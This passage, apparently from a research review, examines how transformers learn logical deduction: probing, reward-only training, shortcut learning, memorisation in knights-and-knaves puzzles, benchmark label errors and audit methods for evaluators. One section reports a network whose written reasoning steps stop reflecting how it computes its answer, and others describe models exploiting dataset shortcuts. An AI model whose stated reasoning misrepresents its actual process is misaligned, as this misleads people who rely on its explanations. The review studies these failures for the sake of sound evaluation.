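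The same technique could also identify more reliably which intermediate statements were provable in networks with more layers. A rotation cannot carry out a deduction, so Sutter and colleagues' objection applies less to this result than to one from a flexible probe. The result still shows only that the vectors contain this information, because the experiments did not test whether changing the vectors would change the answers.

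Vompa and Tammet achieved higher accuracy with fewer parameters by applying one layer eight times in succession instead of using eight separate layers. This imitates forward chaining, which repeats the same operation. With feed-forward networks, accuracy on LP rose from 89.1% to 95.9%. The result supports the suspicion that a standard transformer has trouble partly because each layer must learn its own round of chaining. The gain did not extend beyond the trained depths, and both designs scored 63.4% on problems of depth 7 to 12.

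### Rewarding only the final answer

A program can write any number of proofs for definite clauses, but for most tasks nobody has a supply of correct worked solutions. Reinforcement learning does not need them, because the network produces its own steps and training makes outputs more likely if they end in the right answer. Vompa and Tammet continued training their best networks this way, using a common method called GRPO, but transfer did not improve. Those networks had already learned to write proofs from examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports that whether rewards can teach a network to use steps at all depends on the mix of problems.

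The task has two separate chains of n vertices each. Given all the links and a starting vertex, the network must name the last vertex of the chain that contains the starting vertex. It writes one vertex after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and receives a reward of 1 if that end is correct and 0 otherwise. In terms of logic, it must find the conclusion of a sequence of single-condition rules. The reward does not require the network to follow the links in order, so a network that moved back and forth along the correct chain could receive just as much.

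The main results concern a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. If a fixed share c of the training problems start within a constant distance of the end, the probability that any given step follows the chain forwards reaches 1 − ε within a training time of O(n² / (cε²)). The learned method works from every starting point, including those at distances that never occurred in training. If instead every problem starts at least some fixed fraction of n away from the end, the network's outputs barely change for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

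The reason lies in what happens when an untrained network makes a long jump, a step that changes its distance from the end by two or more. After such a jump, by symmetry, it is equally likely to finish on either chain. The chance S of finishing on the correct one is therefore

S = (1 − h) · S₀ + h / 2,

where h is the probability of at least one long jump and S₀ is the chance of success without any. From a distant start, an untrained network is almost certain to jump somewhere along the way. S then stays near ½ whatever small change training makes to the parameters, so the reward gives no direction. From a start next to the end, a single forward step earns the reward, and training strengthens it at once. The same kind of step works everywhere on the chain, which is why practice on short problems carries over to long ones.

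This agrees with Abbe and colleagues' negative theorem for networks trained without supervision on intermediate steps. In the paper's cycle task, the two vertices are always the maximum distance apart, so there are no simple examples to start with.

The proof assumes that the network already slightly prefers forward steps to backward ones, to represent the effect of pretraining. The proof of success also excludes problems of intermediate difficulty, although these did no harm in experiments. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction on systems of equations in which a variable can depend on several others, just as a conclusion can depend on several conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with about 3 billion parameters, and a smaller model that had seen worked solutions to easier problems of the same kind. The reward depended on the final answer and its format.

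| Model | Difficulty in training | Difficulty in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6% |
| Smaller model | 20 only | 20 | 43.2% |
| Smaller model | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.8% |
| Smaller model | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.7% |

Training only on the kind of problem used in the test gave the worst results. The paper says that generalisation fails entirely without simple examples, but this is too strong, because the models still solved about half of the problems. Training on mixtures of difficulty levels worked much better. Variety alone does not explain the advantage, because simple examples also helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels the same. Training only on very easy problems was not enough either.

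For small transformers trained from scratch, this remedy has two preconditions. The network must already have some tendency to take useful steps, and the data must contain problems that it can sometimes solve with those few steps. Both pretrained models met the first precondition because they had seen some worked reasoning before training with rewards began. The result also applies only to answers given after written steps, not to direct answers.

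### Steps that teach the wrong skill

Correct steps in the training target can themselves create a shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) with a graph in which several chains of equal length start at the same vertex. The network reads the links and a goal, the end of one chain, and must write the path from the start to the goal.

The only difficult decision is the first vertex after the start, because it determines the chain, and every vertex from there on has just one successor. During training, the network receives the correct earlier part of the path when it predicts the next vertex, so it can find every vertex after the first by looking up the link out of the previous one, without using the goal. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, networks learned this look-up quickly but chose the first vertex at random, so they solved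 no more problems than they would have by guessing a chain. The task became easy when the target was the same path written backwards from the goal, because every step was then a simple look-up.

By contrast, the tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues did learn to write paths from the root down. The difference probably lies in the later steps. In a tree, the path can branch at any node, so even near the end the network has to work out which child leads to the leaf, a shorter version of the decision at the root. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph, the later steps need a skill that doesn't help with the first. If so, written steps work as a curriculum only when the easy steps call for the same method as the hard ones.

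The first vertex can be learned. Saparov and colleagues trained a network with no easy later steps in its target, and it gained some ability to search star-shaped graphs, though it needed hundreds of millions of examples.

### Steps that the answer ignores

A network can also learn to write correct steps and then compute its answer without them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied when this happens, using arithmetic instead of logic. They trained a three-layer transformer on sequences such as

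2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96,

where all results are remainders after division by 97. The network can get the last number from the intermediate step, which takes one operation, or from the original problem, which takes two. If the training data is free of errors, both methods predict it perfectly, so a high score says nothing about which one the network uses.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong distinguished the two methods by replacing the 18 in the written step with a random number. The final answer should change with that number if the network relies on the step, and stay at 96 if it works from the problem. After training on error-free data, the answer changed. The network had learned to rely on the step, which takes fewer operations, although nothing in the data favoured that method.

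They then put random errors into a share of the problems and a share of the steps, but kept the final number as the correct result of the original calculation. The network kept relying on the steps as long as errors in them were rare. Above a threshold, which depended on the error rate in the problems, it ignored the steps. With errors in 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps, the network went through three stages during training. Its answers first followed the step, then became nearly random whenever step and problem disagreed, and finally followed the problem. With the error rates reversed, it stayed in the first stage throughout training.

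When the steps often contained errors, ignoring them was more accurate, since the step was wrong ten times as often as the problem. The network still solved its task, but its written steps no longer showed how it had reached the answer, and it could write a wrong step followed by the right result. When the problem was harder, because the first step had to combine two operations instead of one, the network kept using the steps at higher error rates.

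This cause should matter little for SimpleLogic, where a program writes the proofs without errors. It matters more when people or other models write them. By the same reasoning, long proofs should make skipping less likely, because reaching the answer without them takes a network much more computation. Nobody has yet measured that threshold for deduction.

The replacement test, which changes one written value and checks whether the answer changes with it, would work for any network that writes steps. For example, it would show whether Pengmei and colleagues' networks bypassed their steps.

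## Evaluating reasoning in small and large models

Researchers who train a small transformer on logic problems know every training example and can rebuild the data generator if they suspect a flaw. Evaluators of large language models usually have neither advantage. Large models also differ in their pretraining, and they may use intermediate steps that are not shown before giving a short answer. Findings from small networks therefore apply to large models only in part.

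### What changes with size

A large pretrained model has already processed many worked arguments when a study begins, so it may not repeat the failures of models trained from random parameters, such as Maltoni and Ferrara's answer-only network. But pretraining also introduces associations that are irrelevant to logic problems, such as those between the synonyms that SIP-BART confused.

Memorisation is harder to detect when the training data is unknown, because the evaluator can't tell which problems are new to the model. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests whether nine models can complete well-known riddles word for word. All nine completed the one beginning "I speak without a mouth" almost exactly. Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88, which the paper interprets as a sign of retrieval. That is plausible, but a more capable model might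 both remember more text and reason better. Comparing one model's accuracy on riddles it can recite with its accuracy on those it can't would separate the two explanations more clearly.

Direct answers are also harder to guarantee. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, point out that capable models may write out steps even if the prompt doesn't ask for any. Some commercial models also generate long reasoning that the user doesn't see. A one-word reply may therefore follow hundreds of hidden steps, in which case it provides no evidence about what the network can do in one pass.

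### Knights and knaves

Xie and colleagues studied memorisation with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, Ben would be a knight, and his statement would have to be true, but it would be false. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead says "We are not both knights", both roles reverse, so the two puzzles form a minimal pair. In general, a solution has to make the formula

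(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N)

true, where Bᵢ means that person i is a knight, Sᵢ is what that person says, and ⇔ means that both sides have the same truth value. This is a satisfiability problem, so forward chaining is not enough to solve it.

Each puzzle has two to eight people and exactly one solution, and an answer counts only if every role is right. With eight people, a random guess is right once in 256 attempts on average. Without extra training, none of the ordinary models tested in 2024 solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles.

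To measure memorisation, Xie and colleagues alter each puzzle slightly and check whether the model can still solve it. Their memorisation score is

LiMem = Acc · (1 − CR),

where Acc is the share of original puzzles the model solves and CR is the share of those that it also solves after the alteration. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles but only 400 of these in altered form too, the score is (900 − 400) / 1,000 = 50%.

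They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 puzzles of each size, starting at three people, using either answers alone or steps and answers. GPT-4o-mini came close to solving all its training puzzles, but its memorisation score reached about 50% on the eight-person ones. Changing a statement reduced accuracy more than changing names or reordering the statements.

The score doesn't measure memorisation alone. A model that solves 70% of puzzles, seen or unseen, by an unreliable method would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% if its successes on original and altered puzzles were independent. The fine-tuned models' generally higher accuracy on training puzzles than on new ones is better evidence of memorisation. One of the alterations is also misleading. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's score rose to around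 80%. A model that reasoned perfectly but overlooked the new definition would get every role wrong and produce the same result.

As training went on, the memorisation score and accuracy on new puzzles both rose. The score's formula allows this. Suppose a model at first solves 40% of its training puzzles but fails on the altered versions of three quarters of those, then later solves all of them but fails on the altered versions of half. The score rises from 30% to 50%, but the share of puzzles solved in both forms also rises, from 10% to 50%. Xie and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama3-8B, where solved puzzles became more robust to alteration even as the score increased.

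After training on only the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. There are about 10²⁴ such puzzles, so it can't have relied on stored answers. But it may not have learned deduction either. If its errors on different people were independent, 92% accuracy per person would be enough to get all eight right about 52% of the time, and a good set of statistical features might give that accuracy. Training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes, but all the puzzles came from the same generator. Xie and colleagues leave open whether the models learned shortcut rules that solve only some puzzles.

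Llama3-8B also improved when every training answer had at least one role reversed. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that remained correct. But if all numbers of reversed roles were equally likely, an average of three of the five roles in a five-person puzzle were wrong. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when trained on such answers to five-person puzzles. Some of Llama3-8B's gain may therefore have come from something simpler than deduction, such as practice with the form of the answer.

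### Where written steps help

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between written steps and direct answers from 110 papers. Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the total gain came from cases where the question or the response contained an equals sign.

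These comparisons change only the prompt, so they isolate the benefit of writing steps during the test but don't measure what the same networks could learn to do without steps.

Sprague and colleagues also separate planning, which turns the problem into a formal specification, from execution, which solves it. On many datasets, having a plan and then answering directly produced little of the gain. Writing out the execution helped much more, and passing the plan to an ordinary solver program usually worked best. These results agree with the theory for small transformers, in which each written step needs only a short computation.

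The gap between a model's direct answers and its answers with written steps is not fixed. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) rotated one internal vector before the model began its answer. They rotated it towards a direction built from vectors that arise while the same model writes out its steps.

| Model | Direct answer | Written steps | Direct answer after rotation |
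|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 77% | 86% |

On average across 25 tasks, the right starting vector can lead to a correct answer with about a tenth of the usual text. But Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question by sorting its vectors according to whether they led to the correct answer. The method therefore requires knowing the answer in advance, and the direction may carry the answer itself rather than a way of finding it. The result is closer to an upper bound on what the models can work out than to a measurement of it.

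When large models answer without intermediate steps, they can depend on the same surface patterns as small ones. Lin and colleagues report that large models that were state of the art in early 2025 had the same trouble with subtracted variables as their small network. None of these measurements covers the strongest models of 2026, so the gap sizes are probably out of date.

### Shortcuts under written steps

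Writing out steps does not necessarily stop a model from using a shortcut that works for the final answer. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found this with questions on theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe or want. One collection, Hi-ToM, includes questions such as where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks an object is. A model can answer 95% of the collection's questions correctly by simply giving the object's location at the moment when the outermost person, here Nathan, leaves the scene. This works for 99% of the most deeply nested questions.

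Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of eight such collections. They then trained language models on ExploreToM, one of the four, and tested them on Hi-ToM. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training on ExploreToM | New ExploreToM questions | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers as the target | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Rewards, no written steps | 96.1% | 34.0% |
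| Rewards, with written steps | 94.3% | 35.3% |

All three kinds of training raised the score on ExploreToM by more than 30 points and lowered the score on Hi-ToM by more than 8. Written steps made almost no difference to either score. Hi-ToM is an odd choice for a transfer test, since a high score could come from the shortcut. A low score is still informative, because a model that tracked everyone's beliefs correctly would do well whether or not it knew the shortcut.

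The flawed data in ExploreToM also reversed the ranking of the methods. On OpenToM, one of the datasets with no detected shortcut, training with rewards and written steps scored 89.1%, training on correct answers scored 83.1%, and training with rewards but no written steps scored 78.7%. A comparison on ExploreToM alone would have favoured this last method.

Training on generated puzzles can also improve reasoning on other tasks. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, used rewards to train four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on generated problems about fictional worlds, including knights and knaves. The models wrote out their reasoning and improved on five sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For the smallest model, training on questions about fictional people raised scores by 56% to 131% of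 their starting values. Training on written solutions instead of with rewards improved performance only on the generated problems.

Rewards alone don't explain the better transfer, since Zhong and colleagues also used rewards and written steps, but their models got worse. A strong shortcut in ExploreToM is the likelier reason. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the tasks and models also differed.

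### Wrong labels and avoidable steps

Errors in a benchmark distort the scores measured on it. FOLIO is a widely used collection of logic problems in English, with translations into formal logic. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked its validation problems by hand and found errors in about 42.5% of the formal translations and 8.4% of the answer labels. A perfect reasoner would therefore score at most 91.6% against the original labels. A model that scores higher must reproduce some of the wrong labels, which suggests that it has seen them. When Brunello and colleagues retested three language models against corrected annotations, accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points.

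Even with correct labels, accuracy is weak evidence of how a model reached its answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses an automated theorem prover to check the written steps of different models. Models trained for reasoning wrote more coherent logic than general models with similar accuracy. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) has GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate problems into formal statements and prove the results. In the baseline condition, they scored 85% to 87% on FOLIO and 70% to 72% on a second collection. A formally valid proof can still start from a translation that misrepresents the problem, and these scores don't measure how often that happened.

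The stated depth of a problem can be wrong too. Many generators build a proof of the desired length and add distracting rules, but the finished problem may also have a shorter proof. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) count the "mandatory" steps, which occur in every possible proof. The table gives averages for problems labelled as depth 5 in their collections. ProofWriter is a successor to RuleTaker, and FLD×2 is a larger collection with more varied rules.

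| Collection | Steps in the smallest proof | Mandatory steps |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 5.05 | 4.74 |
| FLD×2 | 3.08 | 2.08 |

The label is accurate for ProofWriter and much too high for FLD×2. In ProverQA, another dataset, 54% of the hard problems need fewer premises than the accompanying solution uses, compared with 8% of the easy ones. Comparing a model's accuracy on ProverQA's easy and hard problems therefore gives a distorted picture of how well it performs on longer reasoning.

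Being able to avoid a particular step doesn't always make a problem easier. For example, a problem might consist of a fact and a chain of five implications. If a solver may only apply one rule to the known facts at a time, all five steps are mandatory. If it may also merge two rules into one, as in doubling, there are 42 minimal proofs and no step is mandatory, but each proof still takes five steps and needs every premise. Juran and colleagues therefore state which inference rules they allow. Allowing more rules can only reduce the number of mandatory steps.

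### Checks an evaluator can run

Removing exact copies of training problems from the test set is easy, but some copies differ in their names or the order of their rules. A program can find these by replacing the statements with neutral labels and ignoring the order. In Maltoni and Ferrara's chain task, removing all such copies would leave no test problems, because apart from letters and order, their final generator produces only six negative problems, one for each way to split the chain, and five positive ones, one for each length of chain. The answer-only network had almost certainly trained on renamed copies of every test problem, and it still scored near chance.

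Pretrained models may recognise renamed copies more easily. The models Xie and colleagues studied did better with new names than with changed statements, so a renamed training puzzle is effectively not new to them. Renaming alone can also cause a large drop in accuracy. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the words in planning problems about stacking blocks with unrelated ones. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the structure is identical, but the published accuracy of models from before o1 fell from as much as 62.6% to below 5%. Such a drop shows dependence on familiar wording. A good score on properly separated problems rules out recall of whole problems, but not reliance on a statistical feature.

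**Predicting the answer without deduction.** An evaluator can train a simple classifier on countable features, such as the number of rules and facts, and measure its accuracy on the test set. Zhong and colleagues ask a language model to propose shortcut rules from a few examples, turn each rule into a program and run it on other examples. They count a rule as a shortcut if it beats guessing by at least 20 points. With two balanced labels, a rule that is right 65% of the time would not be counted, so a lower threshold is advisable for logic problems.

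Another version gives the classifier only part of each problem. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) applied this partial-input baseline to the task of judging whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. A classifier could often predict the label from the second sentence alone. For definite clauses, one could delete all the facts. Nothing is provable without facts, so any accuracy above the share of the more common label must come from a correlation between the remaining input and the label.

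A high classifier score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the model uses it. Maltoni and Ferrara's six-layer network, for example, made little use of the clues left in its data. A low score rules out only shortcuts based on features the classifier could use.

**Minimal pairs.** In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Artzi and colleagues had experts make small changes to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changed. These contrast sets are most useful if a pair, meaning an original problem and its changed version, counts as solved only when both answers are right. When the correct answers differ, a model that relies only on a feature with the same value in both problems gives the same answer twice, so it scores 50% on individual problems but 0% on pairs. Random guessing solves 25% of pairs, and a model with 90% accuracy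 on individual problems solves between 80% and 90% of them.

Pairs can rule out any feature that the change doesn't affect, including features nobody has thought of. But the change itself may create features that the pairs can't rule out, and this is a risk even with Vompa and Tammet's r2 pairs.

In a transfer test, the new problems should keep the wording and the kind of rule used in training and differ only in how they are sampled, as RP and LP do. If the wording changes too, the model might fail because it can't read the problem. Training a second copy of the network on the new source shows whether a lack of capacity could explain a failure. When a large model's training data is unknown, testers can't be sure that a source is new to it, because the model may have trained on output from the same public generator. A model that passes may still be relying on a feature that the two sources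 share instead of reasoning.

Testing on deeper proofs shows whether a method works beyond its training range, but other properties of the problems tend to change with depth, including the share of provable queries in both SimpleLogic and RuleTaker. Separate scores for provable and unprovable queries show whether a model simply favours one answer. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) adds that many benchmarks also vary vocabulary, background knowledge and irrelevant information, which makes it hard to attribute an error to depth. An evaluator should therefore keep the size and wording of the problems fixed and count the steps a proof requires instead of relying on its labelled depth. A network that answers without intermediate steps may also fail on deep proofs simply because it has too few layers.

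### A worked audit

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 problems, half true and half false. A classifier that sees only the number of rules answers 750 correctly, and the model being tested answers 900 correctly. The model does more than count rules, but its score doesn't show how much it relies on the number of rules.

To find out, the evaluator scores the model separately on the 750 problems that the feature gets right and the 250 that it gets wrong. Call the two accuracies a and b. Since the total is 90%,

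0.75a + 0.25b = 0.9.

If the model does equally well on both groups, a and b are both 90%. If it solves all 750 problems in the larger group, its other 150 correct answers come from the smaller one, so b is 60%.

A simple model of the behaviour makes these figures easier to interpret. Assume that the network solves a share s of the problems by a method that doesn't depend on the feature, follows the feature on a share f, and guesses on the remaining share g. Following the feature is always right in the larger group and always wrong in the smaller one, so

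a = s + f + g/2 and b = s + g/2.

The three shares add up to 1, which gives

f = a − b and s = a + b − 1.

The table applies these formulas to three possible results.

| Correct out of 750 | Correct out of 250 | Solves (s) | Follows the feature (f) | Guesses (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 675 (90%) | 225 (90%) | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 720 (96%) | 180 (72%) | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| 750 (100%) | 150 (60%) | 60% | 40% | 0% |

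So a model that ignores the number of rules can get the same 90% total as one that relies on that number whenever its own method fails.

These estimates assume that both groups are equally hard, which may not be true. When the feature is the number of rules, the smaller group contains provable queries with few rules and unprovable queries with many, for which a solver has to rule out many routes. Matching the two groups for depth and number of statements would make the comparison fairer, as would running the same audit on a network trained on balanced data. The method behind s may also rely on another statistical feature rather than deduction, so the audit is worth repeating with each feature the classifier can find, and with the best combination of them.

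The smaller group also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate of accuracy. With 150 correct answers out of 250, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. In a test set of 100 problems, the smaller group would have only 25, and the margin would grow to about 19 points, too wide to tell 60% from 72%.

### People fail transfer tests too

One objection to these tests is that they hold networks to a standard that people don't meet. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. Most choose wrongly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but many more choose correctly when a rule of the same form is about who may drink alcohol. Few would conclude from this that people can't reason at all.

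The objection is right that a failed test rules out only a fully general method, not one that works for some problems. The same applies to people, whose results on Wason's task are evidence against the idea that they apply a general rule of logic to every subject.

But the tests allow some errors, and errors can have different causes. People lose track of long arguments, and pencil and paper usually help. That sort of limit can't explain why the BERT trained on LP solved nearly all new LP problems of depth 2 but only about half of the new RP problems of the same depth. The difference in scores is also unlike the one in Wason's task, because the LP and RP problems have equally familiar subjects.

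To test fairly whether people would do better, researchers could let them practise on problems from one source until they made few mistakes, then give them problems of equal depth and size from the other source without telling them that anything had changed. Researchers could then compare people and models by the share of their advantage over guessing that each kept.
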